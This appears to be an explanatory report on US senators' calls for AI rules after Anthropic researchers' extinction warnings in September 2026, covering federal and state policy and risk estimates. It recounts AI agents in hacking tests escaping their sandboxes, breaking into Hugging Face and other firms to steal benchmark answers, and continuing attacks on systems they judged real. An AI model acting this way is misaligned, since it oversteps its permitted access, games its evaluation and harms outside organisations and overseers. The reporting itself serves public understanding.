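# US senators' calls for AI rules after the Anthropic researchers' warnings of September 2026

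## AI incidents and US law before September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude AI models, and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was "correct". The next day OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to OpenAI about a July incident in which its AI agents had broken into another company's computers. By 10 September many Democrats and a smaller number of Republicans had called for new rules, according to Rozen, who covered the week for Reuters. Their proposals differed. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he was working with Majority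 Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about "catastrophic risks", meaning risks of mass death or comparable damage. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reported that Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, was planning a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. The Senate returned from its summer recess on 14 September, seven weeks before the midterm elections. That day Shutt (2026), in *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI*, reported that Congress was not expected to act on AI.

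### The summer's incidents

Coxon resigned after what *A gamble with our lives* (Hajdari, 2026) called "a summer of AI containment failures". The failures happened during safety tests, in which developers check a new model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, before releasing it. In the usual hacking test, developers give an AI agent, a model that operates a computer to carry out long tasks on its own, a target to break into inside a closed network. To measure the most the model can do, they switch off safeguards that would make the released product refuse, which is safe only while the network stays closed.

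The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It did not know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were behind the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes both announcements.

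In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, both running with reduced refusals on a benchmark of hacking skill. The agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers, and entered its production database to get them and cheat on the test. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but no tampering with its public models. Its forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. At least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

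OpenAI's first disclosure did not say what data its agents had reached or how long they had had access, and the two companies' accounts of how the agents got in did not match. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by 24 July others in the industry were pressing for a fuller account. In updates on 28 and 29 July, OpenAI said that the research model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release and had since deactivated. It also said that the agents had got into four accounts on four other online services, and that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, would assess the models' behaviour.

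A technical report on 26 August gave a fuller and more serious account. As Axios summarised it in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, taken complete control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also reached a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and broken into OpenAI itself, where they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud systems. Around late May, an internal team had already seen agents going onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. OpenAI conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

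OpenAI found that its training may have reinforced the behaviour. When the tools that agents were supposed to use were missing or broken, some agents exploited weaknesses in their environment, and training in some cases rewarded them for it. This finding in the report matters more for the argument over AI risk than the count of servers, because a company can fix a badly sealed test network, but a model rewarded in training for breaking rules to finish a task would carry that tendency into any setting. Such training is a source of misalignment, a model's pursuit of an objective in ways that violate what its developers or users intend.

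OpenAI's disclosure prompted other companies to review their own records. Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and on 30 July published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three cases where Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment, the machines had live internet access even though the models had been told there was none. Anthropic judged the cases to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

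The details only partly support that. In all four runs that hit one company, Claude Opus 4.7 reasoned that the system was real but carried on, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its next step would be a real attack if this were the real internet, then reasoned that everything was a simulation after all. Only the newest model, an internal one, stopped once it had concluded that its target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed nothing. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found a fourth case, from January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

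According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta announced in early August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside company's service during a test, and blamed a configuration error by Irregular. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government testing body, reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online in one of its tests. Unlike in the other cases, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes. Google had known since July of three intrusions by its own model, but it alone decided whether to tell the public, and it did not do so until the *Wall Street Journal* asked in September. According to Willison (2026), Google explained that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it found that it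 was inside a real company.

Politicians reacted to these disclosures as they came. On 23 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, put forward the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI to slow, suspend or shut down an advanced model, with penalties of up to $20 million a day (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action*, 2026). The triggers include a model's attempt to evade a shutdown order, ten or more deaths, and economic damage of at least $100 million. On 7 August Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the Meta case, asking how the company decides to lower a model's guardrails for a test (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed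 OpenAI later that month. When Coxon resigned, Congress had been hearing about AI agents out of control for nearly seven weeks.

### Federal policy

No federal statute set safety rules for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The federal government had two voluntary arrangements for pre-release testing, which checks a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before its developer makes it available.

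The older one runs through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with CAISI in 2024 and have since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI joined on 5 May 2026. Under these agreements, CAISI's staff, sometimes with experts from other agencies, test models for capabilities that bear on national security. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. CAISI's findings can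 lead developers to improve their products, but it does not license models, cannot stop a release, and has access only because the companies agreed to provide it.

The second arrangement comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in private on 2 June 2026. The White House had postponed a ceremony planned for 21 May over worries that the order would hurt American competitiveness, and the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency would use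 the process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. A further clause bars reading these provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The order is narrower than the debate that followed it. Its threshold is based on cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the order unless it was also very capable at hacking. CAISI does not appear in the text. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, and the Commerce Department has a consulting role.

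On 3 August the White House said that the framework was complete but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the document. People who had attended the briefings told Axios, for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), that the framework left out open models, which anyone may download and run, and covered only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the 30-day review, a company would limit its own employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to send models close to release rather than early ones. If that description is accurate, the framework would not have covered the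 research model that OpenAI called the main driver of the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

Because the framework was secret, outsiders could not tell whether the review was demanding or superficial. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the framework and the legal reasoning behind it (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On 9 September more than two dozen organisations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026).

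### State laws and the 99–1 vote

The binding rules were state laws. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York followed with the RAISE Act that December, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. They require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess the risks of their frontier models, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois also requires confidential channels and legal protection for employees who raise safety concerns. None of the three requires developers to seek permission before releasing a model.

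Illinois went furthest of the states, becoming the first to require an independent third party to audit a developer's compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement a year later. Only the state attorney general can enforce it. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), far below the $20 million a day in the Lieu and Moran bill. California's legislature had meanwhile passed two more bills, on AI auditors and independent assessment, which OpenAI endorsed.

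AI companies have long complained about a patchwork of state rules. Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states could avoid this patchwork by passing laws that mirror each other until Congress sets a national standard. A blunter remedy is preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Republicans tried this in 2025, when the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

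The Senate was less united than its 99–1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025 suggests. Cruz had led the push for the moratorium but voted against it after a compromise fell apart. Semafor attributed the moratorium's failure to opposition among Republicans, and reported in June 2026 that attempts to override state laws quickly had lost momentum. Trump still wanted Congress to supersede them. Anthropic asked lawmakers that month to leave state laws alone unless they passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. Anyone drafting a federal safety bill in September 2026 therefore had to decide how it would affect state laws.

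### The Senate's procedure and calendar

A new bill normally goes first to the committee that handles its subject, which for AI is often Commerce. The committee may hold hearings. If the chair wants the bill to advance, the committee holds a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. The majority leader then decides whether and when it reaches the floor. A simple majority can pass a bill, but under Senate rules 60 of the 100 senators must first agree to end debate, a step called cloture. Republicans held 53 seats, so a bill that every Republican supported still needed seven votes from outside the party. The House must pass the same text before the president can sign it.

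A senator can skip the usual process and ask for unanimous consent to pass a bill immediately, but a single objection defeats the request. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to try this on 16 September with a bill to require a company-controlled "kill switch" for AI. He told Everett and Gold (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that any broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also afterwards.

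Members of Congress had been saying for months that AI legislation was unlikely to pass in 2026. When Semafor asked Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, early in the summer whether Congress could pass something that year, she answered, "It's June." Many Democrats also had a reason to wait, since an election win would give them more say over the final law.

The Senate's 2026 calendar had senators away from early August to 14 September and for nearly all of October, ahead of the election on 3 November (Roll Call, *Senate releases its 2026 calendar*, 2025). As of 9 September, the House had one more week in session before the election and the Senate had three (Semafor, *House calendar crunch leaves unfinished business*, 2026). Congress already had the annual defence policy bill, lapsed surveillance powers and the farm bill to deal with. The Senate's schedule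 for its first two days back, posted on 8 September, included a vote on a judge and a cloture motion on a cryptocurrency bill (Senate Press Gallery, 2026). The House then went home early, McDaniel reported on 18 September (*Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, 2026). The Senate adjourned on 30 September (Goddard, *Senate Leaves Town Until After the Midterms*, 2026). It had thirteen weekdays from its return to its adjournment, and the House was in town for less than one week of that period.

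Congress had only the lame-duck session left, the sitting between the November election and the swearing-in of new members in January. The Senate had scheduled two days of work in the week after the election and planned to finish for the year on 18 December. A bill that has not become law when a Congress ends expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the next one.

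## What the Anthropic researchers said, and the evidence for it

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a thread on X, accusing both Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a large body of text. The thread had more than 115 million views by the next day (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026) and over 150 million by 10 September (Fortune, 2026).

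Coxon spent only the last four months of the three years at Anthropic. Employees there must stay six months to keep their shares, so he left two months too early to receive any. He offered this to Axios as a sign of good faith: "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He still has equity in OpenAI, though the slowdown he wants is unlikely to make it more valuable. Some coverage got this history wrong, including an NDTV report that printed long extracts from the thread but described a three-year stint at Anthropic.

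### Coxon's argument

Coxon thinks that AI companies are heading for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human help. He expects AI systems to surpass humans soon, become able to break into any computer and transform a whole field overnight, and gain "real power and resources". Developers do not understand such systems well enough to know what they would do with that power. He asked researchers still in the industry whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent model "without a rigorous understanding of its mind".

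Coxon said that many people at OpenAI have not grasped how much is at stake. He said people at Anthropic have, but they believe that no competitor will act responsibly, so they must get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" and objected to a private company taking it on everyone's behalf. The race between the companies was easy to see that week. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reported that on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model. Training had started on 28 August, two days after OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face breach.

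Coxon gave a judgement about where the race leads and an account of what colleagues say in private. Headlines called him a whistleblower, which is misleading because he did not expose a broken rule or a hidden accident. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he worried about what would happen later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he told WIRED Anthropic was easily the most responsible of the companies. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. He wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, "but I hear the same people express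 fear privately".

He asked rather little of governments, and only in vague terms. He addressed most of the thread to other researchers, whom he urged to "call for different conditions" and not to keep their heads down on the grounds that the technology is coming anyway. He doubted that the world was on track to prevent a global race, and wrote that preventing one "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". On Fox News, he argued for international cooperation, saying that an AI arms race would be disastrous. The Daily Wire reproduced the clip in a hostile column. The Megyn Kelly Show, which had his first long interview, presented the ban as a fallback in case companies and governments could not agree to slow down (*Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path*, 2026).

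A ban on improving capabilities would be a far stronger measure than testing models before release, because it would stop training that the public never sees. But Coxon did not say who would impose the ban, how anyone would measure an improvement in capabilities, how inspectors would check compliance in China, or what would end it. Senators who agreed with the post would still have had to work out what to put in a bill. Fortune's AI reporter complained that the post left people anxious and unsure what to do next.

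### Hubinger, Marks and the researchers who joined METR

There had been alarming resignation letters in the AI industry before, but it was unusual for current employees to agree with one publicly, as some at Anthropic did with this one.

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to prevent misalignment. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and estimated the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted these remarks the next morning, and they spread almost as widely as Coxon's.

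In a follow-up quoted by NDTV, Hubinger wrote, "I think the risk from present models is low," a qualification that much of the coverage left out. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to oversee AI systems, also posted a thread, in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Like Coxon, he said the work continues because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Nolan quotes him as saying that researchers have no reliable way of aligning these systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

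Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, names two more specialists who had spoken to NBC. Josh Engels, who had worked on safety at Google DeepMind, said that "there are no adults in the room". Joe Benton, who had led a safety research team at Anthropic, feared that AI might progress "too fast for us to get our act together in time" unless people worried about it now. Both had moved to METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to assess its models after the Hugging Face breach.

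Engels explained his reasoning in his own post, which Kanchwala (2026) summarises in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*. He had enjoyed his job at DeepMind and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He thought recursive self-improvement could bring enormous benefits if it were done safely, but that nobody yet knew how to make AI systems reliable enough for it. As evidence he cited models that had colluded with each other, hacked companies, hidden what they were doing and manipulated people. He did not consider any of these incidents especially dangerous in itself, but he thought they showed that current models were not aligned well enough to be trusted with building their successors. He thought there was a real chance of serious harm from AI within five years, though it was hard to quantify. Bilal Chughtai, another safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned at about the same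 time with a similar warning.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered on 10 September, two days after Coxon's post. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company would continue to test its models aggressively for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and that it was interested in working with the industry on how fast new AI tools are released. In the remarks Geo News published, the spokesperson did not dispute what Hubinger and Marks had written.

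This did not fully address Coxon's concern, which was how fast companies make models more capable. Slowing releases does not limit a model that a company builds and uses only internally, like the research model behind much of the Hugging Face breach.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further that Saturday in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower AI development so that safety work could catch up. He wanted independent evaluators to have access to frontier systems and leading companies to coordinate with governments, and eventually wider international cooperation. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access to its models at the same level as its own employees, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*谷歌研究员离职警告*, 2026). Amodei publicly shared the concern about speed within five days of the resignation, but he and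 Coxon still differed over whether Anthropic should be in the race at all.

### Whether AI developers believe it

The statements contain three claims that need different evidence: that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone, that it could in fact do so by 2030, and, from Hubinger, that the probability is more than 10% within a decade. A survey of researchers can establish what they believe, but not whether they are right.

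The claim about belief has good support. Hubinger and Marks hold senior positions and were describing their own views and those of people they work with. The view was also not new. In 2023 Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that compared the importance of reducing the risk of extinction from AI with that of preventing nuclear war. Nolan notes that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, some of them senior, signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Signing that letter does not commit anyone to a view about extinction, but it suggests that the signers did not consider the danger trivial.

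Critics argue instead that AI companies exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would suit the largest firms. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, but it fits these statements badly. Coxon gave up his shares, and telling the world that Anthropic has no plan for controlling what it is trying to build is unlikely to attract investors. Axios reporters who had talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months also found them increasingly frightened.

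The phrase "the people building AI" is still too broad, since Coxon wrote that many at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. Marks's remark about seniority is one manager's impression of colleagues. Some senior safety researchers are much calmer. Rohin Shah, who heads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, expects developers to see problems coming. He thinks they can already work step by step on the difficulties, such as how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Shah said this in an interview Wiblin recorded in December 2025, before the summer's breaches, and may have changed his mind since.

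The best-known surveys are older still, and they polled published researchers, whether or not they worked at a frontier company. In 2022 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wrote to about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. Another asked for the probability of the same outcome resulting specifically from human inability to control advanced AI systems, and the median answer was 10%.

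Those two answers cannot both be right, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, and extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction by all routes combined. The questions went to different random groups of about 150 people each, which may explain some of the gap. The wording may explain the rest, if people find a specific story more plausible than a general one. In either case, the respondents were not reporting calculated probabilities.

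*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a larger survey, conducted in 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median estimate was again 5% or 10%.

Nolan observes that the 10% from 2022 is close to Hubinger's figure, but the two are less comparable than they look because the survey question had no time limit, while Hubinger was talking about the next ten years. A 10% risk over the next century would be much less alarming. When the 2023 survey limited the question to the next 100 years, the median was 5%. The surveys therefore show that at least a substantial minority of AI researchers took the risk of extinction seriously years before Coxon resigned. They do not show that researchers in general expect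 extinction this decade, and neither survey measures opinion after the progress and incidents of 2026.

### What a 10% risk over ten years means

Neither Coxon nor Hubinger said there was a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, though many readers will have combined their statements and concluded that Anthropic's researchers expect this. Coxon gave a date but no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability and a later date.

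If the risk is the same every year, Hubinger's ten-year figure can be converted into a risk by the end of 2030. If the yearly risk is *r*, the chance of getting through ten years is (1 − *r*)^10. A 10% risk over the decade makes this 0.9, so *r* is about 0.0105, or roughly 1% a year. From Coxon's post to the end of 2030 is about 4.3 years. The chance of getting through that period is 0.9^0.43, or about 0.956, which leaves a risk of about 4%. Hubinger said "more than" 10%, so 4% is a minimum under this assumption. If his actual figure were 20%, the yearly risk would be about 2.2% and the risk by the end of 2030 about 9%.

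The constant rate is only an illustration, and Hubinger's remarks suggest that it is wrong. He thinks the risk from present models is low and that the danger will come from superintelligence, which does not exist yet. If the yearly risk started at zero and rose steadily, the same 10% over ten years would give only about 2% by the end of 2030. But if recursive self-improvement arrived in 2028 and settled the outcome within two years, nearly all of the 10% would fall before 2031. The estimate for 2030 depends almost entirely on when one expects superintelligence, which Hubinger's statement does not specify.

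Even the lower figures are enormous compared with other risks that governments regulate. A 1% yearly chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives a year. If Hubinger were too pessimistic by a factor of a hundred, the expected loss would still be 800,000. The case for new rules can therefore hold even if his number is inaccurate, as long as it isn't wildly wrong and the rules reduce the risk.

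The other warnings are hard to compare because they describe different outcomes over different periods. One came from Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and to be made safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he announced that week that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit.

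| Who | Outcome | Period | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | "Could" |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next decade | More than 10% |
| Marks | Extinction or similarly bad outcomes | Next few years | "Could" |
| Engels | Serious harm | Next five years | Real but hard to quantify |
| Christiano | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control, in which most people could die | Very near term | "Meaningful risk" |
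| Median respondent, 2022 survey | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |

Only Hubinger and the survey respondents gave numbers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) mentions estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more, but these are for "AI catastrophe", which can mean something well short of extinction. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer and a signatory of the 2023 statement, refused to give a figure. She told Fortune (2026) in August that the risk is "not zero" and that "anything beyond that is just me guessing".

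Ibrahim's answer is more defensible. Weather forecasters can test their 10% forecasts by checking whether it rains on a tenth of those days. Nobody can test a forecast of human extinction that way. There is also no past record of superintelligent systems from which to work out a rate, and Hubinger did not publish a model that produces his number. His 10% is best read as a measure of how worried he is. It is still informative, because it is a very different claim from one in a million, but nothing supports treating it as more accurate than 3% or 30%.

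### Whether it could happen by 2030

Because Coxon said only "could," refuting him would require showing that superintelligence cannot arrive by 2030, or that it would be safe if it did, and nobody has shown either. A more useful question is which steps in his scenario have evidence behind them. AI would have to take over most of the work of AI research, and that would have to produce superintelligence within about four years. The methods for aligning it would have to fail, and the resulting system would need both a reason to kill everyone and the means to do it.

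METR has published evidence on two of these points, the failure of alignment and the speed of AI research. Both assessments appeared after the September debate, so senators did not have them when they called for new rules.

On 20 October METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that this was correct. This assessment agrees with Hubinger's remark about present models and is the strongest evidence against reading the warnings to mean that disaster was imminent.

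METR judged the risk to be low mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. If the risk is low because the models are limited, it will rise as they become more capable unless the safeguards also improve.

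METR published its next assessment on 5 November. With access to Anthropic's internal data, it estimated that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal, about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the acceleration probably came from AI's help with the research. METR also thought that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

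This is evidence that the first part of Coxon's path is under way. If the doubled pace held, the four years to the end of 2030 would bring roughly as much progress on such tasks as eight years at the earlier rate, and more if AI's contribution kept growing. But people at Anthropic still direct the research that AI is speeding up, so this is not yet recursive self-improvement. Progress could also be slower in deciding which questions are worth pursuing, because that task is less well specified than the ones METR measured. No one has measured how far present systems are from superintelligence.

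The evidence is weakest for the final step, in which a superintelligent system kills people. The summer's breaches showed that models will break into other companies' computers to finish a task when nobody has asked them to. Engels used the breaches only to support the claim that alignment methods are unreliable, and they do support it. Cheating on a test is very different from wanting to kill people, though a system could be dangerous without wanting that. Nobody can tell from these incidents how likely a superintelligent system would be to kill people, so on this point people are relying on argument rather than observation.

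METR has its own point of view. Engels and Benton work there, and Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes its founder, Beth Barnes, as saying that any "reasonable" civilisation would develop AI much more slowly and carefully. The finding of low current risk is more believable because it goes against what METR's staff might be inclined to find, while the finding of acceleration deserves closer checking because it fits that inclination. Outsiders cannot check it properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

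### How much the researchers' belief proves

If everyone at Anthropic sincerely believes what Coxon wrote, their belief is evidence for it only to the extent that they would be more likely to believe it if it were true than if it were false.

Anthropic would probably have worried employees whether or not their warnings were right, because people who think AI may be catastrophic are drawn to jobs in AI safety, and Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety. Once there, they talk to each other and read the same work. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all came from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately. Coxon gave up shares, which shows that he meant what he said, but people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

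Suppose a reader thinks there is a 4% chance of extinction by 2030, and that insiders would warn of extinction with a probability of 90% if it were coming and 60% if it were not. Hearing the warning should raise the reader's estimate from 4% to about 6%. The 90% and 60% are invented, but any two figures that are close together give a small change.

Insiders have also been sincere and wrong before. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain, wrongly, that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. METR's measurements suggest that the engineer was right about the direction but badly wrong about the date, and the date is what matters for a claim about 2030.

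Christiano's statement carries more weight than most because he changed his mind. He had expected AI to develop gradually and manageably, and now saw a risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". People tend to interpret news in a way that fits what they already think, so a change of mind is better evidence that something has happened than another warning from someone who has always been alarmed.

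Insiders work with models that the public has not seen, and they know what happens in tests. Coxon told Axios that models' awareness of being tested, once science fiction, was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than it otherwise would. Above all, insiders know what their own company can and cannot do. When Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, he is describing his own field at his own company, and few people are better placed to know. That statement deserves much more trust than his 10% estimate, which also depends on how fast AI will progress, how governments will respond and what a superintelligent system would do. The head of an alignment team has no special knowledge of those things.

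The same distinction applies to Coxon, who had less evidence to draw on because he had spent only four months at Anthropic and his background was in pretraining. He could report what colleagues told him and how the race felt from inside, but he was not in a position to know much more than Hubinger about whether alignment would succeed, and he did not claim to be.

Companies themselves rely on insiders' opinions when their tests are no longer informative. In February, Anthropic argued that its Opus 4.6 model posed very little risk of automating research, because it could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. The model had already reached the top of most of the tests meant to measure this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic therefore based its conclusion mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. The reassuring claim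 about that model and the alarming claims of September thus both relied on the judgement of a small number of people at one company.

Axios called the researchers' warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". That is true of the probability, but someone with enough access can check parts of the rest. During its October review, METR saw examples that the public version leaves out. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

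## The Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune draft on catastrophic risk

When Coxon resigned, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune already had a draft bill on frontier models. They were well placed to get it through the Senate. Cruz's Commerce Committee would hold the markup, and Thune, a South Dakota Republican, decided as majority leader what reached the floor. Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat then running for governor, could bring some of the votes that Republicans needed from outside their party. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said that no other AI safety bill had a chance of passing before 2027.

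The three senators wanted to place legal duties on the developers of the most capable models, but only for the most serious harms.

### What the three senators said

Cruz and Klobuchar described those harms differently. Cruz wrote on X that the legislation would "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar's statement to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, was broader. She wanted government oversight of "the greatest risks posed by AI models", and she wanted developers to work with government experts, who would verify and test the models. She told Semafor that "we need to act now and not wait".

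Thune was more measured. On 14 September, his first day back from the recess, reporters asked him whether AI posed an existential threat to humanity. He said there were "some potential consequential risks", and said of frontier models, "Guardrails there make sense to me." He also complained that some people always talk about the worst case, as Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) reported in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*. Nine days later he went a little further. "I do think that the threats are real," he told Kight (2026) for *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*. He thought President Trump, who had publicly dismissed the warnings as a "hoax", was "not really dug in" against new rules.

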